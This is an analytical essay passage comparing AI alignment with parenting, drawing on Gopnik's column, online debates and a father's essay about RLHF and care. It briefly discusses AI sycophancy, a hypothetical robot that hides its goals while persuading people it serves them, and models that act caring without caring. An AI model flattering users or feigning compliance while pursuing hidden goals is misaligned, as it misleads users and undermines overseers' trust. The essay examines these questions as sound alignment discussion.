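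RLHF explicitly limits the pursuit of a high score by penalizing the model for moving away from the starting model. This penalty partly plays the role of a child's other aims because it preserves behaviors the model already had, but it preserves bad behaviors as well as good ones. Unlike a child, a model can't outgrow its raters and find others.

Parents want more from their children than good marks, even though, as Trivers argued, their interests partly conflict with their children's. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column from the days of GPT-3, Gopnik says she thinks AI researchers should learn from this. She points out that humans have always had to produce intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Each generation grows up in a slightly different world, so it can't simply copy its parents' goals. Caregivers pass on what earlier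 generations learned and give children a protected place to experiment.

Gopnik contrasts care with a contract, in which two parties trade their interests against each other. A father looking after a helpless baby isn't trading anything, because he has extended his own interests to include the baby's. She argues that if truly autonomous AIs ever exist, people will have to care for them in this way and help them form their own goals. She fears the alternative, a robot that suppresses its goals and persuades people that it is doing what they want.

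A child will also find it harder to satisfy a parent who wants independence by predicting her opinions. If a son works out what his mother thinks and repeats it, he hasn't given her what she hoped for. He could pretend to be independent, but over the years he would have to make some real decisions.

### How much of upbringing is training

Gopnik's advice assumes that caregivers do much to shape children's values. In the online discussion *We successfully chisel out aligned kids because we understand their inductive biases well*, two contributors disagree about this. One guesses that if someone paid parents to raise children who love playing the piano, about 35% of the children would, compared with about 3% otherwise. But he thinks that almost all values pass between generations without deliberate effort, and that children whose parents never tried to teach them values would still end up fairly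 similar to their parents. The other argues that deliberate parenting does better than chance, but concedes that it may not be the main factor.

Those percentages are guesses, and neither writer claims to have data. *Analogy of AI alignment as raising a child* (2022) gives the example of religious parents who try extremely hard to pass on their faith and sometimes fail. If children's own predispositions shape them more than parenting does, developers who imitate parents' methods are copying the less important influence. A model also has predispositions, which come from its pretraining and from the example answers that developers show it. In the small open models whose developers released every stage of training, most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training.

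### Whether rewards can teach care

*What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* is a much more pessimistic essay by a father of three sons. He doesn't know what his sons' goals are, so he can't say he shares them, but he cares about their wellbeing and their independence from him. He doubts that any kind of reinforcement learning could produce this kind of care in an AI. Models trained with RLHF, he writes, are "trained to be liked, but are unable to love", and he compares them to a narcissistic mother who acts lovingly in public. Training selects for behavior, and it is easier to train a model to act as if it cares than to make it care.

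In Gopnik's column, the AI is the child and people are its caregivers, while in his essay the AI is the parent and people are the children whose independence it should respect. Someone could accept both arguments, since Gopnik never claims that rewards would make an AI love anyone.

A commenter objected that newer models flatter less, and that Kimi K2, trained mostly on verifiable rewards, flattered least. The father replied that sycophancy was only a symptom. An AI that never flattered anyone would still pursue whatever goal its training had given it, probably one that people would later regret. This reply is reasonable, but it means he can't use sycophancy as evidence that models don't care. The commenter's example isn't decisive either, because training on verifiable rewards made OLMo 3 side with its users more often.

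The commenter also pointed out that people can read a model's reasoning and examine its internal activity, which no parent can do with a child. The father doubted that reading the model's reasoning would help for much longer. They agreed that mistakes are more serious with AI, because a sufficiently powerful AI might destroy humanity, which a badly raised child can't do.

The father's account of how parental love evolved weakens his claim that rewards can't produce care. He says evolution created this love through something like reinforcement learning, but by selecting for survival and reproduction instead of judging behavior. Parents who only looked loving would have raised fewer surviving children, however convincing they were. This suggests that the problem is less reward itself than rewarding whatever an evaluator approves of.

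Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner with the boulder is a very small example of the alternative. Its caregiver rewarded it when the other player actually reached the goal, and it kept helping after the caregiver left. But the other player always wanted to reach the green square. The simulation doesn't show what the learner would have done if that player had decided to go somewhere else, and a parent who cares about a child's independence has to be ready for that kind of change.
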